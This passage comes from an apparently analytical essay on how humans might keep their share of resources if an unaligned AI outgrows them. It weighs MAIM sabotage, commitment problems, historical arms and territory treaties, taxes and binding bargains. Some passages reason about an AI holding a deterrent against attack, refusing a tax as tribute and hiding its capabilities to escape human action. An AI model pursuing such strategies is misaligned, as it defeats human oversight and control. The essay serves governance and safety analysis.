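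Slowing a rival without stopping it can still affect shares, because they ultimately depend on the ratio of the two growth rates. In the earlier example, the AI expands a billionfold before it runs out of room, humans start with 99%, and the AI grows at 10% a year while humans grow at 5%.

| Effect of sabotage | Human growth | AI growth | Human share in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 0.3% |
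| Halves both growth rates | 2.5% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Takes three points off each | 2% | 7% | under 0.01% |
| Takes three points off the AI's only | 5% | 7% | 21% |

Sabotage that halves both growth rates only delays the result. If it cuts both rates by the same number of percentage points, humans do worse than before, because their growth was already slower. Sabotage helps humans only if it slows the AI's growth by a much larger proportion than their own.

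### Vulnerable on purpose

MAIM also conflicts with mutual deterrence. It requires each side to be able to wreck the other's data centres, while mutual deterrence requires each side to keep something that the other can't wreck. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. An unaligned AI would have little reason to follow this advice, because it runs on its data centres as well as using them for production, and its own deterrent exists to prevent them from being bombed.

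Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence about each other, and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. Each would also hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that an attack would not be worthwhile. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise recommends resilience and explicitly does not try to restrict the pace of AI progress.

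These alternatives look safer than MAIM, but they protect each side's holdings and leave the shares to competition. Mazarr can accept this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with no moment at which one side could seize everything. If he is right, a panicked attack is less likely. But a steady growth gap could still end the humans' majority, even if no single year looked like an emergency.

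MIRI would set the limit earlier, on things that are easier to count, such as the factories that make advanced chips or the concentration of chips in data centres. A government could monitor these fairly well and block them early, but nobody would get advanced AI or its benefits for a while. Such a general limit would avoid a gap in AI capability by holding everyone back, rather than by letting everyone grow and trying to keep their shares the same.

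Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought sets military intervention aside, so it doesn't address whether a threat could stop a country from outgrowing the world. He finds this route to dominance interesting partly because it breaks no international norm. MAIM in effect proposes a new norm that would treat one kind of growth, if it is fast enough, as a provocation in itself.

### A promise that expires

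Other states would not need to threaten a rising power if they could rely on its promise to use its future strength fairly. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can't rely on such promises. Russia, for instance, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

James Fearon explained the general problem in a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War." War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually some division that both would prefer to fighting. But if one side is growing stronger, it will later be able to demand a better division. It can promise not to, perhaps sincerely, but the declining side knows that nothing will make the rising side keep its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

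Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the trouble comes from large and rapid shifts in power. Suppose two sides divide 100 units of income a year and value each year's income 5% less than the year before's. The declining side could act against its rival now and secure 70 units a year for good. If it waits a year, it could secure only 60. The rival can offer it everything this year, but from next year on will have to leave it no more than 60. Waiting is therefore worth at most

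$$100 + 19 \times 60 = 1{,}240,$$

while acting now is worth $20 \times 70 = 1{,}400$. Here 20 is the value of one unit a year for ever, and 19 is the value of the same income without the first year. So no offer is good enough. If the declining side's prospects slip only from 70 to 69, waiting is worth up to 1,411 and the two can make a deal. In this example they can do so as long as the slip is less than about 1.6 units a year.

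In the first situation, a declining side may be tempted to strike early, while it still has the advantage. Mutual deterrence removes most of that temptation, because a strike would gain it nothing.

It also removes most of the declining side's bargaining power. A growing rival has to compensate the declining side only if that side could do something about the growth. If humans could gain nothing by acting against the AI, they would do better to wait even if it offered them nothing. The promise is no more credible than before, but the AI has less reason to make one.

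### Treaties that fixed a ratio

A treaty can avoid part of the commitment problem by limiting what each side builds now, so neither has to trust the other's future intentions. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 went further and fixed shares, allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five powers scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half-built, and built almost no new battleships for ten years.

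Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. American codebreakers were reading its delegates' telegrams, so they knew it would settle for that. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify most of their western Pacific bases any further. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, thought the bargain worthwhile because Japan could not win a building race against American industry. Japan's economy was about a fifth the size of America's, so the ratio gave it far more battleships than an open race probably would have.

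The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies competed by building cruisers instead. It left out submarines and destroyers. The delegates considered limiting aircraft too, but gave up because a country could convert its commercial planes to military use. MIRI objects to drawing a line around AI research for much the same reason, since the model that writes business software can also help build its successor. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, although France and Italy didn't accept most of its limits.

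Many Japanese naval officers had always resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1940 Congress authorised a 70% expansion of the US Navy, which Japan could not match. The treaty had held the ratio between the battle fleets for more than a decade, but it had not limited the shipyards and steelworks that supplied them.

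SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, was less ambitious. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles at roughly their existing levels, which gave the Soviet Union about 1,600 on land and the United States 1,054. Each side could check the other's launchers by satellite. The agreement didn't limit warheads, so both sides fitted missiles with several each and added thousands over the next decade. It didn't limit economic growth either, and the Soviet share of the two countries' combined output shrank while the limits on missiles mostly held.

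Both treaties dealt with weapons, which governments buy mainly because their rivals have them, so each side could gain by having fewer if the other did too. But governments want economic growth for its own sake, so a treaty limiting it would require each of them to give up a benefit. The Washington ratio is therefore an encouraging precedent for limiting an AI's arsenal, but a much weaker one for limiting its economy.

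### Dividing what nobody holds

States have found it easier to agree about places they couldn't yet use. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica by the 1950s, and three of the claims overlapped, but nobody was making much money there. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve countries agreed to set the dispute aside, neither recognising nor cancelling the existing claims, and to bar new ones. The treaty also banned military bases and let members inspect each other's stations. In 1991 the members added a ban on mining. The arrangement has held for more than sixty years, and no country has gained a share of Antarctica's minerals.

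The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and prohibits states from claiming territory in space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies. But it leaves every state free to use space and sets no limit on how much any one state may use. A country that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could argue that it owned the panels and had made no claim to the Sun. Since 2015 American law has let companies keep the minerals they extract from asteroids, and several other countries have passed similar laws. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called for an international system to share such resources, but no country that launches its own astronauts has joined it.

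Governments have reserved shares of space at least once, on a small scale. Satellites at a certain height above the equator stay over the same spot on the ground, and there is room for only a limited number of them. In 1988 governments agreed to set aside at least one position, in certain radio bands, for every country, including those with no satellites. Rich countries gave up fairly little by agreeing. Sunlight is a much larger resource, and it would be easiest to divide at a similarly early stage, before anyone knows who would win a race for it.

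As of October 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the two countries planned a regular dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). A few days later, Trump ruled out holding the industry back, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). The incident channel could help prevent an accidental war, but it has no effect on which country grows faster.

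Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it would take threats to get governments to accept more than this. In their view, wary rivals won't agree to halt development unless they can detect and stop cheating. To make that possible, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest devices that report where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Mazarr would start with dangers that both governments fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Cooperation is easier there because neither side loses ground to the other.

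### A majority that says no

Within a single country, a government can limit growth by law, without a treaty. Christiano (2019) has something like this in mind in *The strategy-stealing assumption* when he says that a large coalition of humans can stop a minority from doing something bad without having to copy its strategy. He also suggests that a majority could tax savers to take back the advantage that an unaligned AI gets from saving more.

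The size of the tax depends on the kind of advantage it has to correct. To correct the one-time advantage in Christiano's example, humans would have to move 89% of the AI's holdings into their own long-run fund, once, to return the AI's share to 1%. If humans keep saving a smaller fraction of their income than the AI does, they need a permanent tax. When they reinvest 74% and the AI reinvests everything, a 26% tax on the AI's income makes the two grow equally fast, even if humans spend the proceeds. A tax on everyone, with humans spending the proceeds, would slow both sides in the same proportion and leave the eventual shares unchanged.

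Someone would have to collect this tax. Davidson imagines a single AI company that acquires $1 trillion worth of machines and factories and doubles them every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion worth, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because the company's government would have strong national security reasons to step in. A government could step in because a company has no deterrent of its own.

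An unaligned AI that could retaliate would be in a much stronger position than the company. It might treat a 26% tax as tribute and refuse to pay, and humans would then have to choose between giving way and a ruinous fight, as they would over any small encroachment. The majority's power to say no therefore depends mostly on acting before the AI has a deterrent, and an AI that hides its capabilities could shorten or conceal that period.

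The majority also has to act as one. Christiano thinks AIs with simple, explicit goals might unite by agreeing on a compromise between them, while humans struggle to form equally effective coalitions. He lists some ways in which humans could cope:

- hold lotteries to decide who controls pooled resources;
- divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly and let each member decide what to do with its part;
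- let members vote to overrule particular uses of shared resources.

He thinks these would work well enough for people who want flexible influence that this failure wouldn't be a big problem.

### The price of enforcement

According to Carlsmith, the majority might have to forbid anyone to create agents with locust-like values. It might also have to limit everyone's expansion into space, reproduction, technical progress and military power, since an agent that wanted only to grow could arise anywhere. He compares this with the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

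He doubts that such control is possible. Whoever ran it would need great foresight, and would have to prevent conflict and changes of values within their own ranks while leaving people free to learn and change their minds. He also warns that people who want more control tend to picture the version they would like best, and may instead get incompetence, stagnation or totalitarian rule. A limit could leave its enforcers at a serious disadvantage if they met an alien civilisation that had not limited itself, although Carlsmith guesses that no aliens are near enough to matter.

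He still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of constraint on competition, at least against values like the locusts'. A commenter on his talk gave another reason for policing. If physics allows someone with few resources to trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of space itself, somebody would have to prevent this everywhere. That would be a strong argument for control, whatever people thought about growth.

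An authority strong enough to protect resource shares by holding down every rival's growth could also take almost anything from anyone, so in practice it would control most of the total. If humans ran it, the 99% would be safe from the AI, but the few people in charge might have more power over that 99% than the rest of humanity combined. Christiano hoped the resources would go to what humans in general want, and an oppressive enforcer could prevent that even without an unaligned AI.

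### Bargains that bind

A rising power can't make a credible promise because nothing will force it to keep its word later. An AI might be able to make one if it could show humans its goals and code, and could reliably design its successors to honour an agreement. It could then promise to take no more than a fixed fraction of everything, however powerful it became. Davidson suggests that countries might similarly use AI to commit themselves never to break up a trading bloc. Carlsmith mentions a common hope that better technology will make coordination easier in general.

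The AI would accept a fixed fraction only if it did at least as well as it could without a deal. Suppose it thinks it has a one in ten chance of winning everything, and that humans would stop it otherwise. If it cares only about its average share, it won't accept less than 10%. If its chance of winning rises to one in two, it won't accept less than half. Humans who want to keep about 99% would therefore have to bargain while the AI still thinks its chances are about one in a hundred, and they would need some way to check that it had really bound itself. They would have to bind themselves as well, which may be harder for them. A government can't easily bind its successors, so an AI that gave up its deterrent in exchange for a human promise would have trouble being sure that the promise would be kept.

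Some agents wouldn't agree to limit their growth even if every promise were sure to be kept. Suppose humans and a paperclip maximiser are racing to expand, and the race uses up 40 of the 100 units of resources they could otherwise share. Both gain by slowing down, since each gets 50 units instead of 30. But a locust wants only to grow, so it doesn't count the 40 units as a loss. Humans could offer it some of their own resources to slow down, but it would use them to grow faster, and they have nothing else it wants.

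A threat might still work on a locust, because it can't grow if humans destroy it. So it could respect a border indefinitely while expanding everywhere else. Carlsmith admits that he chose the example partly because it makes coordination fail, and that only a narrow range of values is likely to make an agent this hard to bargain with. An agent that wanted growth and also cared about something else, even paperclips, might agree to grow more slowly in exchange for enough of that other thing.
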